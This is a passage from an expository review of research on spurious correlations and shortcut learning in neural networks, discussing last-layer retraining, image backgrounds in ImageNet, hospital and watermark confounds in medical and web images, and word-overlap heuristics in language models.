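Some of the gain may come from balancing the labels rather than from breaking the spurious correlation. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues sampled both labels equally often and ignored the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose to 67.5%, a gain more than half as large as the one from balancing the groups. This fits the odds above, where the rarity of toxic comments matters far more than mentions of an identity. The method of balancing also matters, since discarding data to balance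 the labels lowered the score to 51.2%. On Waterbirds and CelebA, sampling the labels equally often raised the score by less than the variation between runs.

### Wider gaps in balanced data

Simplicity bias might also widen the gap between groups when they are the same size and no spurious feature exists. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They chose one pair of categories that a network separated easily, flowers and aquatic mammals, and one that was harder to separate, medium-sized mammals and carnivores. They merged the pairs into a two-class task, with flowers and medium-sized mammals in one class and aquatic mammals and carnivores in the other. The easy and hard groups were the same size, and group membership did not predict class.

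They first trained separate networks on each group and took the difference in test accuracy as the expected gap, $\tilde{d}$. They then trained networks on both groups together and measured the observed gap, $d$. The ratio $k = d/\tilde{d}$ is the amplification factor. For example, if separate networks reach 95% and 85% but a joint network reaches 94% and 79%, the gap grows from 10 points to 15 and $k$ is 1.5.

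Joint training widened the gap. The network learned the easy group first, and although it eventually classified all the training images correctly, its test accuracy on the hard group remained lower than expected from the separate networks. Bell and Sagun also report wider gaps than expected in two more natural settings: estimating age across racial groups and recognising household objects across income levels.

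These results suggest that part of a worst-group gap can remain after researchers balance the data. But Bell and Sagun call a group simple if the model scores well on it, so they measured how easy the group is for that model, not the complexity of a feature or a decision boundary. Two tasks that share a network could also interfere for reasons other than simplicity. The experiment therefore shows that easy groups gain an advantage, but it is weaker evidence that simplicity causes it.

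Differences in difficulty may also explain why a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy remains on CivilComments after correction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* compares several methods that use group labels. The highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 70.1%, from a method with an average accuracy of 87.2%. The same method leaves a gap of only about one point on Waterbirds. Many of the remaining errors on CivilComments could come from comments that are hard to judge.

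### Retraining only the last layer

When a network misclassifies a duck on a lawn, it may have failed to learn what ducks look like, or it may have learned this but given the lawn too much weight. Last-layer retraining helps to tell these cases apart. The method has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original data with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and freeze all the earlier layers.
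3. Take held-out examples with known groups, and sample them so that every group is equally large.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.
5. Repeat the sampling and fitting ten times, and average the resulting weights.

The new layer can only reweight features that the network computes. If worst-group accuracy rises sharply, those features must already have contained much of the information needed.

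| Dataset | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 94.2% | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 91.3% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 87.2% | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The retrained models have much higher worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy. A sample of 10,000 photographs with CelebA's usual mix would include about 85 blond men. The new layer would make about 35 fewer mistakes on them but about 400 more mistakes overall. This is probably because half the people in its training data were blond, so it predicts "blond" more readily for everyone. Whether the retrained model is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to fail a small group consistently than to make more mistakes spread across everyone.

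Another test on Waterbirds suggests that the networks had learned to distinguish the birds but gave the background too much weight. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on the usual data rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. A network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh a bird that the network could classify correctly on its own.

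Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to compare ERM with group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both models, it was 91.1% with ERM and 90.0% with group DRO. Across their datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Most of the specialised methods' original advantage came from better last-layer weights, not better features.

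This result favors ERM, but much of the network's knowledge came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer, without training its features on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they also trained the features on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Waterbirds can therefore show that a pretrained network keeps its knowledge of birds despite a misleading background, but it is a poor test of whether a network would acquire that knowledge.

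The method also has an advantage over ERM alone because it learns from held-out images that ERM doesn't train on. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of water birds on water and on land, so it probably contains more than 100 water birds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

Results on medical images are less encouraging. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining often failed to improve networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the spurious feature is a chest drain. They suggest that these networks already weight their features well. If so, the lower scores for patients without drains may come from weak features or harder cases, which a new last layer cannot fix. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert also examined medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They concluded that the method can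 improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### When the complex feature fades

Stacked images, also called dominoes, allow a test without pretraining. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports results for three kinds, all with a zero or a one on top. The bottom half shows a seven or a nine in the first kind, a coat or a dress in the second, and a car or a truck in the third. The researchers trained networks from random weights on data in which the top digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

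At 95% and 99% correlation, a new last layer could classify the lower half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. At 100%, worst-group accuracy before retraining was zero for all three kinds of lower half, and accuracy after retraining depended on the kind. For sevens and nines, worst-group accuracy rose to 99%.

To check whether the networks had learned the lower half, the researchers also trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to recognise the lower half. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy on sevens and nines, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Networks trained on the full images with a perfect cue did no better on clothing or on cars and trucks. So there is little evidence that networks trained with a perfect cue learned anything specific to the photographs.

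Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found that long training can make the photograph's class even harder to recover from the network's features. In their training images, they paired each of the ten digits with its own CIFAR-10 class. At intervals during training, they froze the network and fitted a new last layer to predict the photograph's class on images with random pairings. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, then fell by about eight points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A network trained on the photographs alone reached about 90%.

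Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory of small networks may explain why. When the starting weights are tiny, the units of a two-layer network soon line up with a few directions that depend on the data. The weights grow along these directions and stay negligible along the others. For one dataset that no straight line can separate, they show that the network eventually keeps only those few directions, assuming that a four-unit version converges as it did in their experiments.

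In the image experiment, the information about the photographs had weakened but not disappeared. Without a penalty on large weights, the new last layer kept its accuracy late in training, but its weights had to be about 50 times as large.

The decline also depended on the cue being perfect. When 5% of the digits did not match the photograph, accuracy no longer fell late in training, although the network still favoured the digits. Natural cues usually have exceptions too, so this decline is probably much rarer in natural data than in dominoes with a perfect cue.

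## Image backgrounds in ImageNet: useful evidence or shortcut

If a photographer's watermark appears on many pictures of one kind of object, a network can use it to predict the label. Almost everyone would call this cue spurious, because the watermark has nothing to do with the object. Backgrounds are harder to judge. Fish usually appear in water, both in training photographs and in the world, so a network that treats water as a sign of fish has learned something true. Whether water counts as spurious depends on whether people will also use the model on fish in boats, in markets or on plates.

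### Separating objects from their backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measures how much networks depend on backgrounds. It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and made new versions of the test set. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, on each version after three kinds of training. Random guessing would score 11%.

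| Version of the test image | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on four times as many images of the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only, with strips of it covering the object | 40.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background from the same class (Mixed-Same) | 73.8% | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class (Mixed-Rand) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |

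Xiao and colleagues measure dependence on the background by the gap in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 20, 14 and 6 points for the three networks. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which also lower accuracy, so they don't compare Mixed-Rand with the original photographs. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy is 20 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the originals, but 14 of those points are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the new background still fits the class.

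These losses are much smaller than those on stacked images, where shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One reason is that premise 3 does not hold here. The background alone predicts the class far better than guessing but much worse than the whole photograph does, so a network can become much more accurate by learning about the object.

The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five architectures trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Training on four times as many images narrowed it from 20 to 14 points in the table, but the gap hardly changed in a separate experiment on dataset size.

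More accurate ImageNet models extracted more information from backgrounds but depended on them less. They did better on every version of the test set, including the one with backgrounds only, and improved faster on Mixed-Rand than on backgrounds alone. The least accurate model in the comparison scored 67.9% on ImageNet and had a gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate scored 80.0% and had a gap of 7.8.

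### The worst background and the usual one

The most alarming result comes from backgrounds chosen to cause errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background, pasted behind other objects, made the network predict "insect" up to 52% of the time.

The 87.5% figure reflects the worst of many backgrounds tried on each object, so we can infer little from it about ordinary use. If each background had only a 0.2% chance of fooling the network on a given object, independently of the others, at least one of 1,000 backgrounds would succeed for about 86% of objects ($1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86$). Real backgrounds differ widely in how often they fool a network, but having many attempts has the same effect.

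To see how backgrounds affect recognition in unaltered photographs, Xiao and colleagues compared the network's answer on each photograph with its answers on the object over a random background and on the background alone. The background misled the network trained on ImageNet-9 on about 3% of photographs, where it recognised the object over a random background but not over the real one. On about 35% of photographs, the network was right about the whole photograph but wrong about the object over a random background. This 35% probably overestimates how often the network needs the background, because a random background can itself mislead and the pasting adds errors. Even so, backgrounds helped far more often than they hurt on data like the training data.

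### Context as evidence

People use context too, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious correlations". They tested the effect of giving a model only a crop around the object.

Cropping lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, from 82.1% to 77.2% on ImageNet. On Hard ImageNet, a subset in which objects and backgrounds are strongly related, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 57.3%, though part of that loss came from crops that missed the right object. Cropping also lowered accuracy on a dataset of fungi, whose species often grow in particular surroundings. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, cropping raised accuracy from 60.9% to 64.6%.

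Janouskova and colleagues then combined the two views, using the model's answer from the crop when it was confident enough and its answer from the whole image otherwise. With this method, SigLIP2 scored 82.4% on ImageNet and 65.9% on ImageNet-A, better than with either view alone. The combination did worse than crops alone on Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of dogs whose backgrounds change in the test set. A different network scored 38% on whole images and 94% on crops, but 83% with both, because the misleading background still determined some of its answers.

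### When using the background pays

How a model uses the background matters as much as how often the background misleads it, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has to tell fish from birds in 100 photographs. In 80, the animal is clear and the model can always recognise it. In the other 20, the animal is too blurred to identify. The background fits the animal in a share $h$ of the clear photographs and the same share of the blurred ones.

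A model that ignores backgrounds gets the 80 clear photographs right and guesses on the other 20, for an accuracy of 90%. A model that uses the background only when the animal is blurred gets $80 + 20h$ right, which is better than the first model whenever $h$ is above 50%. A model that always follows the background gets $100h$ right, which is better than the first model only when $h$ is above 90%.

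| Photographs in which the background fits | Ignores the background | Uses it only when the animal is blurred | Always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 84% | 20% |

Networks trained on stacked images behave as described in the last column, while those trained on ImageNet are closer to the column before it. A misleading background can still change how the ImageNet networks classify a clear object.

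Xiao and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation for real networks, because they also trained one on Mixed-Rand images, where the background is useless. Let $G$ be the accuracy gained by using backgrounds when they fit, and $L$ the accuracy lost when they are random. Using backgrounds raises expected accuracy as long as the share of images with random backgrounds is below

$$q^* = \frac{G}{G + L}.$$

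The network trained on original photographs scored 86.0% on original photographs, and the network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 73.2%, so $G$ is 12.7 points. On Mixed-Rand images, they scored 53.6% and 71.5% respectively, so $L$ is 18.0 points. The break-even share is therefore about 41%.

That figure probably overstates how useful the background is, because the network trained on Mixed-Rand had never seen an intact photograph. A network trained on Mixed-Same is a fairer comparison because it also learned from pasted images. It was only 3.1 points more accurate than the Mixed-Rand network when backgrounds fitted the class and 20.2 points less accurate when they were random, so the break-even share is about 13%. This may be too low, because replacing a background with another from the same class still breaks finer links between an object and its own surroundings. The break-even share for natural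 photographs plausibly lies between the two figures.

Both figures treat all errors as equally serious. But if a driver-assistance system relies on fields to recognise cows, it may miss a cow on a motorway, which is more dangerous than missing one in a field. If errors on unusual backgrounds are five times as serious as other errors, $L$ is multiplied by five and the break-even shares fall from 41% and 13% to about 12% and 3%. Relying on backgrounds can therefore be a net benefit when a network sorts holiday pictures but a net harm when the same network is used for driving.

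### Relearning what the background means

A model could avoid this choice if it could find out what backgrounds mean in each new setting. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, developed a way to do this without any labels from the new setting. They call core features stable and spurious ones unstable, so for fish, shape would be stable and water unstable. Their method works as follows:

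1. Train a model on data from several settings to predict the label from stable features only.
2. In the new setting, use that model to give every unlabelled image a provisional label.
3. Train a second model to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features.
4. Correct the second model for errors in the provisional labels.
5. Combine the two models' predictions.

The correction makes the method work even though the provisional labels are often wrong. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the provisional label, $Y$ the true one and $X_U$ the unstable feature, with 1 standing for "fish". If the provisional labels are right for a share $\epsilon_1$ of fish and $\epsilon_0$ of other animals, then

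$$\Pr[Y = 1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose that both shares are 75% and that 70% of the animals in water get the provisional label "fish". The formula gives $(0.70 + 0.75 - 1)/0.5 = 0.90$, so 90% of them really are fish. In a bird reserve, perhaps only 30% of the animals in water would get that label. The formula then gives 10%, and the model learns to treat water there as evidence against fish.

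The method combines the predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise be counted twice. For example, if half the animals are fish, and the shape alone gives a 60% probability of a fish while the background alone gives 90%, the combined probability is about 93%.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that this approaches the best possible prediction as the number of unlabelled images grows, provided that the stable model does better than chance and its predicted probabilities are accurate. The stable and unstable features must also be independent among examples with the same label in the same setting. Photographs can easily violate that last condition. For example, murky water changes the background and also makes a fish's shape harder to see.

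On Colored MNIST, where the colour's relation to the label reverses in the test set, the method raised accuracy from 70.6% with stable features alone to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled examples from the test setting. Gains were smaller on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where adapting to the new style added 2 to 3 points. On medical images of tissue, all the methods tested did about equally well after careful tuning.

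The method also needs many images from the new setting. It can learn that water predicts different labels in a bird reserve, but not that one photograph from an ordinary setting is an exception. Given a single photograph of a fish on a lawn, it would still treat the lawn as evidence against the label "fish".

### Accuracy falls gradually as the mismatch grows

ImageNet-9 compares backgrounds that fit the class with random ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested backgrounds between these two extremes. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted objects from 918 classes into 260 of these scenes to make about 954,000 test images.

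For each image, they measured the distance between the pasted object's class and the class that the scene originally showed. A trained classifier stores a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists for two classes, the distance is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|},$$

which the researchers averaged over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale.

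All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew, with no sudden collapse at any distance. The loss between the closest and the most distant pairs ranged from 9 to 19 points and averaged 14.5. Adjusting for the size and position of the objects, and for the difficulty of particular scenes and cut-outs, reduced the average loss to about 10 points.

However, the steady decline is an average over 260 scenes, and in 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. Most of the strong declines came from natural scenes, while scenes with roads, rooms or furniture more often showed a weak or opposite effect. The result also depends on the measure of distance. When Bersch and colleagues used the classes' positions in a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, accuracy fell and then rose.

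Two control tests show that the background was informative but that the models relied more on the object. Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower with plain or noise backgrounds than on the original photographs. When the object was removed, six representative models still picked the correct class out of 1,000 for 13.3% of images, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Some errors seem to come from how a model weighs the evidence. One model that processes images as a grid of patches sometimes gave the wrong final answer even when many patches indicated the right object. A rule that used the patches to choose between the model's top two answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this gain on the same images they had used to tune the rule. This resembles the finding on Waterbirds that networks often recognise the bird but give the background too much weight.

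### Unusual backgrounds and vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, usually in far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. This training could make them depend less on particular backgrounds, or give them new associations. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a caption, on CounterAnimal, a dataset of unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal on common and uncommon backgrounds. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

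Wang and colleagues found losses of this kind in every CLIP model they tested. Larger models and cleaner training data reduced them to around 10 points in the best cases, while more data alone did not reliably help. But the dataset included only animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, so the results do not show how common such losses are.

Later work suggests that backgrounds may not cause most of these losses. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, blocked different regions of an image to see which ones supported a CLIP model's answer. They attributed only 6.7% of its errors on CounterAnimal to the background, with nearly the same share on common and uncommon backgrounds. On ImageNet the share was 9.1%. Confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more common. *Are We Done with Object-Centric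 Learning?* (2025) provides similar evidence. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed when everything except the object was masked out.

These low shares may understate the background's influence. If a model mistakes a cheetah in snow for a snow leopard, the spots may supply most of the evidence even though the snow changes the prediction, and the analysis would attribute the error to the animal. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of scene. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Part of the average loss may come from the editing itself, as it did in ImageNet-9.

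Newer models that answer questions about images have similar difficulties. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if an object was present in an unedited photograph. Some questions were about objects that were present but out of place, such as a train in an office, and others were about objects that the scene suggested but did not contain, such as a ball on a baseball field. On 50 ordinary questions, GPT-5 had a perfect F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms. On 50 questions about the same photographs that went against the context, it scored about 61 out of 100. The two sets of questions were about different objects, however, so some may have been harder to see. On 2,000 questions that went against the context, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

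*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often this matters in ordinary questions. GPT-4o wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions about real images. Checks by a model and by people, along with tests on generated images with and without the suspected cue, firmly attributed 124 of those errors to a spurious correlation, or about 1% of the errors and 0.2% of the questions. This is a low estimate because the checks were strict and covered only wrong answers.

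On those 124 questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 41% expected from guessing, although they answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly. Training one of the models on generated examples of some of the correlations raised its accuracy on the others from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Some of that loss may be a side effect of training on a small, unusual dataset, but it also suggests that the model had been using similar associations to get ordinary questions right.

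## Shortcuts found in data where nobody planted them

ImageNet backgrounds usually lower a network's accuracy, but not to chance. In other natural datasets, accidental cues have caused failures nearly as large as those on stacked images. These failures are the strongest evidence that benchmarks with planted cues do not exaggerate the harm of simplicity bias. In several cases, researchers had collected examples with different labels from different places, so anything that revealed an example's source also helped to predict its label. This is usually called source-label confounding.

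### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new images from both hospitals and from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers attribute the higher rate at Mount Sinai to sicker patients and looser labelling, since the software that labelled the hospital's images also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

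They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose that a share $a$ of the patients with pneumonia and a share $b$ of the others come from Mount Sinai. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and breaks ties by tossing a coin, has

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b).$$

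Zech and colleagues report an AUC of 0.861 for ranking images by hospital alone, which ignores the lungs. With two equally common labels, a cue that is right 86% of the time would score the same. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

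The table shows the AUC of networks trained on one hospital or both.

| Trained on | Both hospitals pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the last row occurs because the shortcut inflated the first figure. A network can raise its score on the pooled test by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which doesn't help within one hospital. The shortcut didn't clearly make the network worse. Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as one trained on that hospital alone. In Indiana it scored higher than either single-hospital network, although the differences are uncertain because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

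A second experiment gives more evidence of real harm. Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, keeping overall prevalence at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
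| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the label, the networks did better on familiar data and tended to do worse in Indiana. In the most skewed samples, the hospital alone would score only about 0.76 by the formula above, so even a moderately predictive source seems able to do harm. However, the Indiana scores have wide margins of error, and the margins for the first and third rows overlap.

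### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained networks on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. This makes $a$ equal to 1 and $b$ equal to 0 in the formula, so any systematic difference between the collections is a perfect cue. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this near worst-case confounding.

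To test its effects, DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, taken from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They built a second one from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. When the networks moved from the dataset they were trained on to the other one, AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Guessing would give 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Using a single region didn't prevent the problem, because the positive and negative images still came from separate collections, made in different periods and partly in different hospitals.

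Those scores come from unedited X-rays. The researchers edited images only to find out which cues the networks used. In one pair of images, they gave the negative image the left-right marker from the positive one, which raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The reverse swap lowered the positive image's probability only from nearly 100% to 99%, so the marker was not the only evidence the network used. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate.

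A drop in performance between hospitals can have other causes. Positive images in scientific articles may show unusually clear signs of disease, for example, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test counting only Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted such signs. The gap remained, and simpler networks did no better. Ordinary differences between scanners could still explain the drop, since they could confuse even a network that looked only at the lungs. *Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Classification* provides more direct evidence. It reports that penalising networks for learning features that reveal the source dataset raised AUC on held-out data by up to 0.13.

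The scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may also overstate the networks' performance. Differences in patient positioning carried over from one dataset to the other, so the networks could have used the same shortcut on both.

In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative images. The institution then no longer perfectly predicts the label, but this isn't enough. In the pneumonia data, Mount Sinai and NIH each supplied both kinds, and the hospital was still a strong cue because their proportions of positive images differed so much.

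### Watermarks on cartons

Many of the photographs labelled "carton" in ImageNet's training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that the watermarks contain the names of carton factories or of people to contact there, and they suggest that the link between watermark and label comes from how such pictures appear on the web. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that earlier researchers had found one network using the watermark, and adds that the same pictures often have a web address or timestamp in the corner.

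None of the cartons in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50 recognises 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall. This gap is the harm on unedited data, though some of it may exist because plain boxes are hard to recognise. Cartons are one class out of 1,000, so raising carton accuracy to 76% would improve overall accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points.

To measure reliance on the cue, Li and colleagues laid a similar watermark over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which confirms that the network treats the watermark as a sign of a carton. Across all the models they tested, the average loss in overall accuracy was 10.7 points, and the smallest was 3.1.

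But that association probably doesn't account for most of the lost accuracy. The watermark raised ResNet-50's average predicted probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points, and the average across models was 1.7, so many of the new errors must have gone to other classes. Hidden parts of the object explain some of them, but apparently not many, since retraining only the last layer on images with random watermarks cut the loss from 25.4 points to 5.8. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks influence many ImageNet classes besides cartons, so a single overlay may push predictions toward several classes at once.

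This test, like shuffling the digits, measures reliance on the cue. If one in a hundred photographs in ordinary use had such a watermark, ResNet-50 would lose about 0.3 points on average.

Larger and more varied training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The CLIP models in the comparison lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points on ImageNet-W, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points when the watermark appeared. One of the web collections used to train such models, with up to two billion images, also contains watermarked cartons, so collecting more images from the web does not remove the correlation.

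### Word overlap as a sign of meaning

Strong cues can arise in text even without any difference in source. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the answer is usually yes. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply it, even though it contains the same words.

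*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models had learned to rely on this overlap. It used hand-written sentence templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the overlap rule is right half the time. HANS covers three versions of the rule, in which the shared words can appear in any order, as an unbroken run, or as a complete grammatical unit.

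BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it scored 95% to 99% where the rule gave the right answer, but only 16%, 4% and 16% on the three kinds of pair where the rule was wrong, when guessing would have scored 50%. The sentences were harder than usual for people too, but crowdworkers scored about the same on both halves, 75% and 77%.

This failure is as severe as those on stacked images, even though the cue was rare and sometimes wrong. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the broadest version of the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule applied to about 0.6% of the training set and was right for 89% of those pairs. About half of the exceptions contain a negation in the first sentence only, which a model could handle with another crude rule. The researchers suspect that exceptions are scarce because crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

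Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MNLI's 392,702 training examples gave BERT a nearly perfect score on HANS and left its MNLI accuracy unchanged. Some of the improvement came from learning the templates, since BERT had mixed results on kinds of sentence left out of the added pairs. Still, the improvement shows that the original failure was not due to a limit on what BERT could learn.

HANS contains far more exceptions to the overlap rule than ordinary data does. In a test set with the same mix as MNLI's training data, fewer than one pair in 1,000 would contradict the rule, so a model that got all of them wrong would have almost the same average accuracy.

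### Later language models

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) measures shortcuts on ordinary test questions. It examines ten models that answer questions by picking words out of a passage, all trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. It covers five known shortcuts, such as preferring answers of a certain length or answers close to words from the question. For each shortcut, it divides SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, then compares the models' accuracy on the two sets.

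Accuracy was an average of 3.6% to 7.2% lower where the shortcut failed, depending on the model. The drops were largest for answer length, at 10% to 17%. These losses are far smaller than BERT's on HANS. This may be partly because the questions are natural, so a model that relies on a shortcut can often fall back on other evidence. Questions where a shortcut fails may also be harder for other reasons, in which case these figures overstate the harm from relying on it.

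The choice of training data made a larger difference. The same kind of model dropped by an average of 15% after training on TriviaQA and 16% after training on SearchQA, about five times the drop after training on SQuAD.

Štefánik and colleagues also found that different datasets contain the same kinds of shortcut, so a test on a new dataset can miss them. They ranked the models by reliance on shortcuts and by accuracy on each dataset, then measured the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation questions, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Similarly, *Think Twice* (2023) reports that methods meant to remove shortcuts can raise accuracy on new datasets without reducing reliance on the shortcuts.

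Evidence about general-purpose language models is less complete. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that these models rely on accidental links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, and do worse when a structure appears in a different area. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the links. The study did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

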